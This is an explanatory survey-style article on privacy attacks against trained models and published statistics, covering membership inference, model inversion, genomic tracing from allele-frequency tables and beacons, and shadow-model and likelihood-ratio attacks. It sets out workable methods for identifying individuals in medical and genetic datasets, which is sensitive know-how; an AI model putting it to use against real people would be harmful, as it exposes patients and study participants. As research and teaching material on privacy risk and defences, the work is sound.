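# Privacy attacks on trained machine-learning models: model inversion, training-data reconstruction and tracing

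## What can a trained model give away about its training data?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. The examples are often personal, such as medical records, purchases or photographs of faces, and an organisation that publishes a model or sells access to it normally keeps them private. Privacy attacks on trained models try to recover some of that information. They range in severity from finding out that one person's record was among the examples to recovering a photograph or a passage of text nearly unchanged. The field grew out of work on published statistics. From 2003 onwards, computer scientists showed that tables of counts and averages can expose the individuals behind them, and researchers later applied the same reasoning to neural networks.

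### How a classifier learns

A hospital clinic might have patients log in at a kiosk by looking into a camera. The kiosk uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and each class is one patient number. To build the classifier, the clinic might collect 20 photographs of each of 500 patients and pair each photograph with the patient's number. Each photograph is an example, the number is its label, and the 10,000 pairs make up the training data.

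The classifier is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a photograph as a grid of pixel values and outputs 500 raw scores, or logits, one per patient. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the final values are positive and add up to 1. Each value is the model's confidence in the corresponding class, and the kiosk logs in the patient with the highest one. This calculation doesn't guarantee that the model is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with a confidence of 0.9, for example, are right nine times in ten.

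Training sets the weights, which start out random. A loss function measures each error. With the usual choice, the loss on a photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct patient, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a confidence of 0.1 gives 2.3. The training program then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times for all the photographs. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise L(f(x; θ), y), where x is a photograph, y its label, f the model and L the loss. This procedure raises the confidence on the photographs in the training data, but doesn't guarantee an improvement on new pictures of the same patients.

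### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. A visitor at the kiosk has this kind of access, as does a programmer whose app sends pictures to the clinic's server. The model may return all 500 confidences or only the patient number with the highest confidence, which gives the attacker much less information. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, perhaps because the clinic installed the model on every kiosk and someone stole one. This attacker can compute gradients and run any number of queries without anybody noticing.

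The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "white-box" more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks, to mean full knowledge of the system, including the training data. An attacker who already had the training data would have nothing left to find out about it, so the narrower definition in *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits privacy attacks better. In that definition, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and sometimes gradients.

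Attackers usually bring outside knowledge as well. It may be data of a similar kind, such as public photographs of faces, or data from the same source, such as other pictures of the clinic's patients. Outside data can partly make up for limited access to the model. Wen and colleagues compared ten attacks, and the two that work with black-box access both depend on outside data.

### The families of attack

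Tracing is deciding whether a given record, which the attacker already has, was in the training data. In machine learning it is usually called membership inference. The term "tracing" comes from the study of published statistics, which *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reviews. Even a yes-or-no answer can harm people, and the survey's examples are participants in a drug trial and patients of an abortion clinic. At the login clinic, a "yes" on a neighbour's photograph identifies the neighbour as a patient.

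In model inversion, the attacker has the model and a patient number but no photograph, and wants to recover that patient's face. The simplest method uses the training formula but keeps θ fixed and searches for the image x that minimises L(f(x; θ), y), changing pixels until the confidence for patient 212 is high. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) also covers inversion attacks that try to rebuild one unknown input from the model's prediction for it. At the clinic, that input could be this morning's picture from the kiosk camera, which was never in the training data.

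Attribute inference is the form of model inversion suited to tabular data. For example, an attacker who knows most of a patient's record uses a model to infer the one hidden field. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, classifies it as "partial inversion".

In reconstruction, an attacker tries to recover particular training examples, exactly or almost exactly, from a model's weights, its outputs, or the updates that several hospitals exchange when they train a model together. Extraction is reconstruction in which a generative model, which produces text or images, outputs the training example. It does not apply to the login classifier, which outputs only numbers, but it would apply if the clinic had also trained an image generator on its photographs. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety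 Institute, makes nearly the same distinctions.

| Attack | The attacker holds | The attacker wants | A success yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Access to the model; one complete record | To know if the record was in the training data | Yes or no |
| Model inversion | Access to the model; a class, such as patient 212 | An image of that class | A typical face for patient 212 |
| Attribute inference | Access to the model; a record with one gap | The missing value | A guess at, say, the patient's ethnicity |
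| Reconstruction | Usually the weights or training updates | The training examples themselves | A particular photograph, exact or close |
| Extraction | Usually query access to a generative model | Examples that the model can repeat | A training image or passage of text |

One of these attacks can help with another. An attacker who can trace well can also guess a missing attribute by trying each possible value and checking which version of the record traces to the training data. Going from tracing to reconstruction is far harder. Wen and colleagues describe tracing as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem, and there are far too many candidates to test them all. A 64-by-64-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades can take 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms, a number with almost ten thousand digits. A generative model can make the search feasible by supplying plausible candidates. Wang and Luan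 (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that extraction can then reduce to tracing: the attacker samples many outputs and tests which of them were training examples.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019), a survey, treats membership inference as a kind of model inversion, and Wen and colleagues count model inversion as the first data reconstruction attack. The abbreviation MIA stands for membership inference attack in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) and for model inversion attack in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), from the same month, so readers have to check which attack a table of results refers to. "Model extraction" means copying the model, not recovering its training data, although a good enough copy can give a black-box attacker something close to white-box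 access.

### Population facts, typical images and training examples

Suppose the clinic uses its photographs to train a second classifier, which recognises a genetic disorder from the shape of the face. If it works, anyone can use it on a photograph of a stranger and learn something about the stranger's genes, even though the clinic's data contains no picture of that person. The attacker has learned a fact about the population, which is the kind of fact the clinic built the model to find. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) discuss a very similar case in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and conclude that the builder of a model that works on new people cannot prevent such inferences, because the correlation holds for everyone, whether or not they were in the sample.

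A typical image of a class is more specific than that, but it is still not a training example. When Shokri and colleagues inverted a classifier of animals and vehicles, the resulting images did not match any picture in the training data. The best one, for "truck", looked vaguely like the average of all the trucks. NIST also says that inversion generates images similar in meaning to the training images and cannot directly recover the training data. But in the login classifier each class is one person, so the class average combines twenty pictures of the same face, which may be enough to recognise that person.

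Researchers also differ on the goal of inversion. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) defines it as producing images semantically similar to the identities in the data. *Confidently Wrong* describes it as reconstructing private samples of the target class, and measures how far each reconstructed image is from the nearest real one. An attack can meet the first goal even if its images are far from any real one.

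A training example could be the only photograph in which patient 212 has a plaster on the left cheek and a wall clock shows ten past four. Neither detail is part of the patient's typical face or implied by facts about the population, so an attacker who recovers both has recovered that photograph.

### The baseline test

These cases can be sorted by whether the attacker could have inferred as much if the person had not been in the data. The test compares two versions of the model, one trained on the full data and one trained on the same data without that person. Anything the attacker can infer equally well from both does not result from the person's inclusion. Differential privacy turns this comparison into a guarantee by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a computation's output.

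The idea is older than the attacks on neural networks. Dwork (2011) illustrates it with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums go up after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. This happens whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than from her participation. The finding also helps her, since it leads her to a programme for giving up smoking. Dwork and colleagues use the heading "The Attack that Isn't" for supposed attacks that only detect such correlations.

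Tracing needs no separate check, because the attacker is already trying to establish whether the record was present. For the login classifier, the answer depends on how many photographs are removed. Removing one photograph of patient 212 would barely change the typical face for that number, but removing all twenty would leave no class 212 to invert. The inverted face may therefore reveal almost nothing about any one photograph while still revealing a good deal about the person.

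Comparing an attack with a guess made without the model is especially important for attribute inference. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attacks with imputation, which fills a gap in a record from its other columns, without access to the target model. On a set of Texas hospital records, always guessing the most common ethnicity was right 72% of the time. Imputation also scored 72%, and the best black-box attack scored 74%. Three of the four attacks tested did no better than guessing the most common value in three of the four settings.

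Access to the weights improved the attack, at least for attackers who started out knowing little. In another experiment on the same records, the attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 similar records to learn from, imputation got about 62 right and the white-box attack about 64, a difference within the margin of error. With only 50 similar records, imputation got 24 right, the black-box attack 33 and the white-box attack 50.

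That last gain is real, but it comes from having access to the model, whereas the baseline test measures the effect of including a person in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans attribute their attacks' success to what the model reveals about the whole distribution, which also exposes patients outside the training data. Attribute inference can meet the stricter standard, though. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) attacked artificial records made to imitate a real table, in a set-up designed to separate the individual's contribution from population-level knowledge. The attacker could infer individuals' secret attributes more successfully than population-level knowledge would allow.

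Not everyone accepts that population inferences are harmless. Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode for the view that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it allows more accurate guesses about an individual, whether or not that person's record is in the data. Their 50-record experiment gives this view some support, since the attacker learned a correlation from the model that he could not have worked out alone. The baseline test measures the risk a patient takes by handing over a photograph, which is a separate question from whether a hospital will hurt people by publishing the model.

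### Memorisation and overfitting

A model that had absorbed only general patterns would pass the baseline test for everyone. Real models also memorise. Wen and colleagues use a definition by Vitaly Feldman, which applies the with-and-without comparison to the model's own answer on example i:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i, after training on all the data] − Pr[correct on i, after training on all the data except i]

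A score near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because the example was in the training data. For face classifiers trained on celebrity photographs, the score fell from 1.000 with 1,000 training images to 0.301 with 20,000. Overfitting is a property of the whole model, which does better on its training data than on new data from the same source. Shokri and colleagues found that a larger gap was associated with more leakage. A model that sorted shoppers into 100 groups was right on 99.9% of its training records and 65.9% of new ones, and 93.5% of the records that their tracing attack identified as training data were in the training set. For a two-class model of census records, the accuracies were 84.8% and 84.2%, and the attack did no better than random guessing.

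However, overfitting does not fully explain how much a model leaks. The census model may also have leaked little because a two-class output carries little information, and one shopping model built on Amazon's service had a wider gap between training and test accuracy than Google's but leaked less. NIST cites a result by Feldman that a model has to memorise some training labels to come close to the lowest achievable error on new data, so better training would not remove all memorisation.

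## How can published averages reveal that one person's DNA was in a study?

In the best-known case of tracing from published statistics, geneticists showed in 2008 that averages over a large group can reveal whether a particular person belongs to it, even if that person supplied only a thousandth of the group's DNA.

### Allele frequencies and association studies

Any two people's genomes are almost the same, but at millions of positions some people have one chemical letter and others have another. Geneticists call such a position a single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, and the alternative letters alleles. Most SNPs have only two alleles, labelled A and B here. People have two copies of nearly every position, one from each parent, so a person can be AA, AB or BB, and their share of A at that position is 1, 0.5 or 0. The average of these shares over a group is the group's allele frequency.

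A genome-wide association study compares allele frequencies at hundreds of thousands of SNPs between people with a disease and people without it. If allele A has a frequency of 0.34 among the patients and 0.30 among the others, a gene near that SNP may affect the disease. Other laboratories can use the full table of frequencies to check the findings or look for further disease genes. Scientific journals required researchers to make such tables available, according to a fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2008).

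Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) write in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that forensic scientists and geneticists both assumed nobody could identify an individual from pooled SNP data. The tables therefore seemed safe to publish.

### Adding up small differences

Homer and colleagues started from a forensic problem, which is to find out whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture of many people's DNA. A study's frequency table poses the same problem in an easier form, without most of the measurement noise. The attacker needs the target's genotype, the study's frequencies, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. For SNP number j, let Y_j be the target's own share of allele A, M_j the frequency in the mixture or study, and Pop_j the frequency in the reference population. The score for that SNP is

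D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

It is positive if the target is closer to the study than to the reference population. Suppose the target is AA, and A has a frequency of 0.500 in the reference population and 0.503 in the study. The score is then 0.500 − 0.497 = 0.003. On its own this means almost nothing, since chance easily produces a difference of that size. But if the target took part, the target's DNA pulled all of the study's frequencies slightly towards the target's own genotype. Chance differences go in both directions and largely cancel over many SNPs, while the pull always goes the same way. The test therefore takes the average of D over all s SNPs and divides it by its standard error:

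T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

For an outsider T should be near zero, and for a participant it should be well above zero.

An attacker who already has someone's genome can still learn something from that person's presence in a study. For example, membership of the patient group in a schizophrenia study reveals that the person has schizophrenia, which the genome does not. The attacker also does not need to start with a name. *Aftermath of Bustamante Attack on Genomic Beacon Service*, a paper on genetic privacy, recounts how other researchers inferred surnames from anonymous genomes by matching the Y chromosome against genealogy websites.

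To test the method, Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from people whose genotypes were already public through HapMap, a catalogue of human genetic variation. One of their eight mixtures contained equal amounts of DNA from each of 41 people, and another contained equal amounts from each of 47. For four more, they diluted these pools with DNA from 184 other people, so that each original member supplied about 1% of the DNA in two mixtures and about 0.1% in the other two. They measured the mixtures on commercial chips that read roughly half a million SNPs. In all six mixtures, the test identified every member of the original pools with no false positives. It separated members from non-members just as well with 50,000 SNPs as with 504,605.

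The other two mixtures, which they made in two versions each, contained DNA from only two people, one of whom supplied 10% or 1% of it. The test found both contributors but also flagged their relatives, whose scores fell about halfway between those of members and non-members. A forensic laboratory would count these matches as false positives, but a privacy attacker can use them to learn from a mother's genome that her son was in the study, without ever having seen the son's genome.

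The experiment was somewhat easier than a real attack would be. For each mixture, the HapMap people who were not in it served as both the reference population and the non-members that the test had to reject. Including someone in the reference group moves Pop_j towards their own genotype, which lowers their score. A stranger in neither group would score higher and so be harder to tell apart from a member.

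Homer and colleagues simulated pools of 10 to 1,000 people by drawing from 1,423 real genotypes and adding measurement noise. With 25,000 SNPs, they could detect someone whose DNA made up 1% of a pool at a p-value below one in a million, and 50,000 SNPs were enough for someone whose DNA made up 0.1%. They caution that p-values this small are only approximate.

### The same test as an inner product

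The distances simplify if every attribute has only two possible values. Code these as +1 and −1, and let y_j be the target's value, q_j the study's average and p_j the population's average. If y_j is +1, the distance |y_j − p_j| is 1 − p_j. If y_j is −1, it is 1 + p_j. Both cases equal 1 − y_j p_j, and in the same way |y_j − q_j| equals 1 − y_j q_j. The score for one attribute becomes

D_j = (1 − y_j p_j) − (1 − y_j q_j) = y_j (q_j − p_j)

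and the total over d attributes is

S = Σ y_j (q_j − p_j)

Mathematicians call a sum of products like this an inner product. S is large if the target tends to have +1 where the study's average is above the population's and −1 where it is below.

Suppose a study has 100 participants and 10,000 independent attributes, each +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half. If the attacker knows this, every p_j is 0 and S is the sum of y_j q_j.

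For an outsider, y_j is independent of q_j. Each product is as likely to be positive as negative, so the score averages 0. Since q_j is the average of 100 random signs, its variance is 1/100, and multiplying it by +1 or −1 doesn't change that. The score is the sum of 10,000 such products, so its variance is 10,000 × 1/100 = 100 and its standard deviation is 10.

For a participant, q_j includes the participant's own value divided by 100, so y_j q_j includes y_j²/100, which is 1/100 whether y_j is +1 or −1. Over 10,000 attributes, these contributions add up to 100. The other 99 participants add random noise, as before, with a standard deviation of 9.95. A score of 50 is about five standard deviations from both the average for non-participants, 0, and the average for participants, 100, so an attacker who accuses everyone scoring above 50 will be wrong about once in 3.5 million cases.

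With n participants and d attributes, a member's score averages d/n and the noise is about √(d/n), so members and outsiders are about √(d/n) standard deviations apart. If d equals n, the gap is only as large as the noise, and the attacker can do little better than guess. The attacker needs several times as many attributes as participants, as these figures for 100 participants show.

| Attributes | Average score of a member | Standard deviation | Errors with a threshold halfway |
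|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 5.7% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.00003% |

Real SNPs are less informative than these idealised attributes. Neighbouring SNPs are usually inherited together, so half a million of them carry only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones. SNPs for which nearly everyone has the same allele also add less to this score, because a member's expected contribution, (1 − p_j²)/n, is then close to zero. This is partly why Homer and colleagues excluded SNPs with allele frequencies below 5% or above 95% from their simulations.

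### How much the attacker has to know about the population

Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues, in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool* (2009), analysed the power of such tests in order to tell researchers how many SNPs they could safely publish. Their approach compares two explanations of the target's genome. Either it is a random draw from the population, or it is a random draw from the study. If x_j is 1 when the target has the rarer allele and 0 otherwise, and if p_j and p̂_j now stand for that allele's frequency in the population and in the study, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

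L = Σ [ x_j log(p̂_j / p_j) + (1 − x_j) log((1 − p̂_j) / (1 − p_j)) ]

The later paper *Differentially private genome data dissemination through top-down specialization* treats this test's power as an upper limit for any method of detecting an individual. When the two sets of frequencies are close, each term is roughly (x_j − p_j)(p̂_j − p_j) / (p_j(1 − p_j)). The sum of these terms is the inner product again, but with more weight on rare-allele matches.

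Dwork and colleagues state the result as a theorem in their survey of attacks on private data. If the study publishes exact averages, an attacker can keep both kinds of error below δ with a number of attributes proportional to n log(1/δ) and a reference sample of size proportional to n. Going from one error in 100 to one in 10,000 therefore only doubles the number of attributes needed. The attacker needs the reference sample to estimate the population averages. In the worked example, estimating them from 100 people instead of knowing them would raise the standard deviation from 10 to about 14, leaving a gap of seven standard deviations.

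A large reference sample does not help if it comes from the wrong population. If a study recruits in Finland and the attacker's reference group is Italian, almost any Finn will resemble the study more than the reference group, whether or not they took part. To address this, Homer and colleagues suggested using some of the SNPs to work out the target's ancestry, or adjusting the score against a second reference group that matches the target, which reduces statistical power somewhat.

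Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, tested the method on public genotypes. They found that the scores of people outside the study depended heavily on the method's assumptions, which made it hard to choose a threshold, and that false positives were more common than researchers had believed. A high score therefore should not be treated as proof that a particular person took part. The tables are still not safe to publish, because an attacker who has genomes from other people of the target's ancestry can see how outsiders score and adjust the threshold.

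The size of modern studies is a stronger reason for reassurance. In *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies*, Bacanu (2017) argues that sharing these data is unlikely to threaten participants' privacy. He cites Peter Visscher and William Hill's result that the power of tracing in an ethnically uniform group depends roughly on the number of independent markers divided by the number of participants, the same ratio as in the worked example. With 50,000 independent markers, members of a 500-person study score ten standard deviations above outsiders on average. The gap falls to one standard deviation in a study of 50,000 people and to about 0.3 in a study of 500,000.

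### Tracing from distorted averages

If exact averages are dangerous, an obvious remedy is to publish slightly wrong ones, by rounding them or adding random errors. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (2015), showed that this can fail even if the errors are large and the attacker knows almost nothing about the population. The only reference data their attack requires is one random person from the population, whose values are z_j. It declares the target a member if

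Σ y_j q_j − Σ z_j q_j > √(8 d ln(1/δ))

To pass the test, the target's data must match the published averages much better than a random person's data do. Someone who wasn't in the study passes with probability at most δ, however inaccurate the averages are. The proof assumes that the target and the reference person are drawn independently from the same population and that each person's attributes are independent of one another, so ancestry and linked SNPs remain problems.

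The attack needs more attributes when it uses a single reference person. The difference between two random people's scores is of the order of √d, while a member's advantage is of the order of d/n, so d must be larger than about n² for the advantage to stand out. Suppose the population averages are spread evenly between −1 and +1, and a study of 100 people publishes exact averages of 10,000 attributes. A member's average advantage is then about 67 and the standard deviation of the difference is about 52, which is not enough. With a million attributes, the advantage is about 6,700 and the standard deviation about 520, which is enough.

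With enough attributes, the attack works even if the published averages are off by 0.5 on the scale from −1 to +1. An allele frequency of 0.40 could then appear as 0.65, which would make the table useless for most research. The survey gives an intuition for why this much error does not prevent the attack. If all n people in a study have +1 for some attribute, the published average must be at least 0.5. If they then switch to −1 one at a time, the published average must end at −0.5 or lower. It therefore falls by at least 1 in total, or at least 1/n per person on average. Any table that is even roughly accurate has to depend on its participants to this extent, and the attack adds up that dependence over many attributes.

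The theorem assumes that the population averages are uncertain and vary smoothly over a wide enough range. Without this assumption, organisers who already knew the population averages could publish those and ignore the study's data, leaving nothing to trace. The theorem guarantees only that the attack will find at least one participant, because the organisers might have computed their averages from a small random subset of the participants, and the table would then contain no information about the others. But if the distorted table depends only on the exact averages for all participants, as it does when the organisers round them or add random errors, the attack finds each participant with high probability.

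An attacker needs fewer attributes if the averages are more accurate and the reference sample is larger. In a study of n participants, if the errors are at most α and the reference sample has roughly 1/α² people, the requirement drops from about n² attributes to about α²n². For 1,000 participants and errors of 0.1, that means about 10,000 attributes instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The attack then finds on the order of 1/α² participants. When the number of attributes is below these limits, differential privacy can prevent tracing and still keep the averages accurate enough to be useful.

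### The link to fingerprinting codes

The mathematics behind these results came partly from efforts to stop piracy, as did the word "tracing". A film distributor can hide a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, so that a leaked copy identifies whoever leaked it. Customers who conspire can compare their copies and mix the versions wherever they differ, to hide who leaked the film. They can't find a mark that is the same in all their copies, so it survives in the pirated version. A fingerprinting code is a set of patterns that lets the distributor identify at least one of the conspirators, however they mix their copies.

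A study's participants correspond to the conspirators, their attributes to the marks, and the published table to the pirated copy. If all the participants have +1 for some attribute, a reasonably accurate table must show a value near +1, just as a pirated copy must keep a mark that all the conspirators share. The comparison also explains why the general theorem guarantees only that at least one participant can be traced. Conspirators can leak one member's copy unchanged, which exposes nobody else, and researchers can likewise compute a table from only a few participants' data.

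Earlier attacks with fingerprinting codes worked on inaccurate averages, but they assumed that the population averages followed one rather unnatural distribution and that the attacker knew them exactly. *Robust Traceability* removed both assumptions. Dwork and colleagues conclude that the fingerprinting attacks and the attack by Homer and colleagues are special cases of a broader phenomenon that is not specific to DNA. The inputs can be any large set of averages, and a neural network's weights are also calculated from many people's records.

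### Beacons that answer only yes or no

A genomic beacon is a web service that answers yes or no to questions such as "Does any genome in your collection have the letter A at this position?" It publishes much less than a frequency table. *Controlling the signal*, a paper on protecting beacons, explains why this kind of sharing is needed. As organisations collect more genomes, they find more rare alleles, and a doctor who finds one in a patient has trouble judging whether it matters without data held elsewhere.

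Rare alleles also make beacons vulnerable. Suppose a beacon holds the genomes of 1,000 people, and so 2,000 copies of each position, and the target has an allele with a frequency of one in 10,000. If the target is in the beacon, the answer is always yes, apart from sequencing errors, so a single no almost rules the target out. If the target is not in the beacon, the chance of a yes is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. With ten independent alleles this rare, the chance that all ten get a yes falls to about four in 100 million.

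Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante (2015) demonstrated the attack in *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons*. Their test did not require the attacker to know the allele frequencies. In simulations, 5,000 queries were enough to trace someone in a beacon of 1,000 people. In a beacon they built from 65 real European genomes, 250 SNPs were enough. As with mixtures of DNA, the test could also detect relatives.

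An attacker can sometimes go further and recover part of a genome. In *Genome Reconstruction Attacks Against Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons*, Kerem Ayoz, Erman Ayday and Ercument Cicek (2021) describe an attacker who knows that a certain person joined a beacon in its latest update and compares the beacon's answers from before and after. If an answer changes from no to yes, at least one newcomer has that allele. Correlations between SNPs help the attacker infer other alleles and, if several people joined at once, sort the alleles into separate genomes. The attacker can then use visible traits such as eye colour to pick out the target's genome, and use that genome to trace the person in a second beacon, perhaps one for people with HIV. The objection that tracing requires the target's genome does not apply here, because the attacker starts without it.

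Frequency tables can also expose parts of patients' genomes. *Robust Traceability* cites an attack by Wang and colleagues that used correlations between SNPs to reconstruct these parts from a study's published statistics.

### The response of the US National Institutes of Health

NIH had required researchers to apply for individual genetic records, an arrangement called controlled access, but had posted allele frequencies and other summary statistics publicly. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) describes this two-tier system and how NIH partly withdrew it. On 25 August 2008, four days before Homer and colleagues' paper came out, NIH removed the files of aggregate statistics from the public part of its databases. The Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds medical research, also restricted access. NIH later combined many of the aggregate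 datasets into a single collection, the *Compilation of Aggregate Genomic Data*, under controlled access.

In November 2018, after consulting researchers and the public, NIH reopened access to most studies' summary results. It concluded in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) that open access had great potential benefits and posed little risk to participants. The exceptions are studies with particular privacy concerns, such as those of geographically isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits. The institution that submits the data decides whether a study is an exception.

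In a draft policy from December 2025, NIH likewise proposes that summary results typically should not be under controlled access, although individual genomic data would be, with narrow exceptions (NIH, 2025). Its definition of summary results includes allele frequencies for groups of people with a particular disease, the kind of table that prompted the withdrawal in 2008. NIH accepted comments on the draft until 18 March 2026.

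Open access is easy to defend for studies with hundreds of thousands of participants, but less so for small ones. NIH's examples of sensitive studies concern who the participants are and what condition they have, not how many there are. In the idealised model above, a study of 200 people with a common disease that published 50,000 independent SNPs would separate its participants from everyone else by about 16 standard deviations.

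## Can the same test show that a record was used to train a neural network?

The same comparison works on a neural network, even though a network has no published averages. In the genomic test, each participant shifts the study's frequencies slightly towards their own genotype. Training a neural network lowers its loss on the training records, so a record's loss tends to be lower if it was in the training data. An attacker who has a photograph and its label can calculate that loss from the model's confidence in the correct patient. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as an extension of the earlier tracing attacks on medical data.

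A neural network is harder to attack in one respect. Simple arithmetic shows how far one participant moves an average, but nobody has a comparable formula for how much training on one photograph lowers the network's loss on that photograph. The attacks below differ mainly in how they estimate the expected loss.

### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues worked around the missing formula by training their own models. Their attacker collects data similar to the target model's, draws several training sets from it and trains a "shadow model" on each to imitate the target model as closely as possible. The attacker chose these training sets, and so knows which records were used to train each shadow model. The attacker queries every shadow model with records from inside and outside its training set, and labels the resulting lists of confidences "in" or "out". Another classifier, the attack model,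 is trained on these labelled lists to distinguish the two kinds of output. Finally, the attacker queries the target model with the record being tested and passes the target model's confidences to the attack model, which classifies them as "in" or "out".

The attack needs only black-box access. Shokri and colleagues ran it against models they had trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One dataset consisted of hospital discharge records, so membership in it reveals that someone was in hospital.

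### A threshold on the loss

In 2018, Samuel Yeom and colleagues proposed a much simpler attack, which classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. It requires no shadow models, but the attacker has to choose the threshold. The survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes a version in which the attacker knows the model's average loss on its training data.

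Carlini and colleagues tested the loss-threshold attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They trained a classifier on 25,000 pictures and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should be surest of membership. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it classed as non-members, it was always right. Many pictures are so easy that a good classifier gets them right whether or not it was trained on them, so a very low loss often means only that the picture is easy.

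### Why researchers report success at a low false-positive rate

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Early papers usually reported balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers when half the candidates are members. Carlini and colleagues show the weakness of this measure with two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, although only the first reliably exposes whether any particular user is a member.

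Balanced accuracy is even more misleading when few of the candidates are members. Suppose an attacker has 50,000 photographs, of which 500 were in the training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% has a balanced accuracy of 80%. It flags 400 members but also 9,900 non-members, so about 96% of the photographs it flags were not in the training data. A second attack, with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, has a balanced accuracy of only 55%. But it flags 50 members and about 50 non-members, so about half of the photographs it flags were in the training data.

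The share of accusations that are correct is the attack's precision. If π is the share of members among the candidates, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Share of members among candidates | Precision with TPR 80%, FPR 20% | Precision with TPR 10%, FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 92% |
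| 1% | 3.9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 9% |

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Unlike precision, these two rates don't depend on the share of tested records that are members, which is often unknown. By this standard, the loss threshold found no members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%.

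### Correcting for difficulty

The problem with easy pictures has a remedy. Lauren Watson and colleagues call it difficulty calibration in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*. The attacker trains one or more reference models without the record and subtracts the target model's loss from theirs:

score(x) = average loss of the reference models on x − loss of the target model on x

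An easy photograph has a low loss under all the models, so its score is near zero. A photograph gets a high score if its loss is much lower under the target model than under the reference models. The reference models play the same role as the reference population in the genomic test. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), early attacks used one threshold for all records, and adjusting the threshold to each record greatly improves the results.

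Difficulty calibration corrects the attacker's score and does not change the model. Despite the shared word, it is unrelated to the calibration of a classifier's confidence.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, combines shadow models with a correction for difficulty. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of the available data, so that some are trained on the photograph and others aren't. For each model, the attacker converts its confidence p in the correct patient to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out confidences close to 1 and gives the converted values a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The attacker then fits one normal curve to the values from models trained on the photograph and another to the values from the rest. The score is the height of the first curve at the target model's value, divided by the height of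 the second at the same value.

Suppose the target model has a confidence of 0.99 in the correct patient, which converts to about 4.6, and each curve has a standard deviation of 1. For a badly lit photograph, the "out" models might average 2 and the "in" models 5. The ratio is then about 27, which is fairly strong evidence of membership. For a clear photograph, the "out" models might average 4.5 and the "in" models 5. The ratio is then about 0.93, so the same confidence of 0.99 is no evidence of membership.

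Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no test finds more members at a given false-positive rate than one based on the ratio of the two probabilities. LiRA only approximates that ideal test, because it uses a single number from the model and assumes normal distributions. Even so, it found about ten times as many members of CIFAR-10 at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks.

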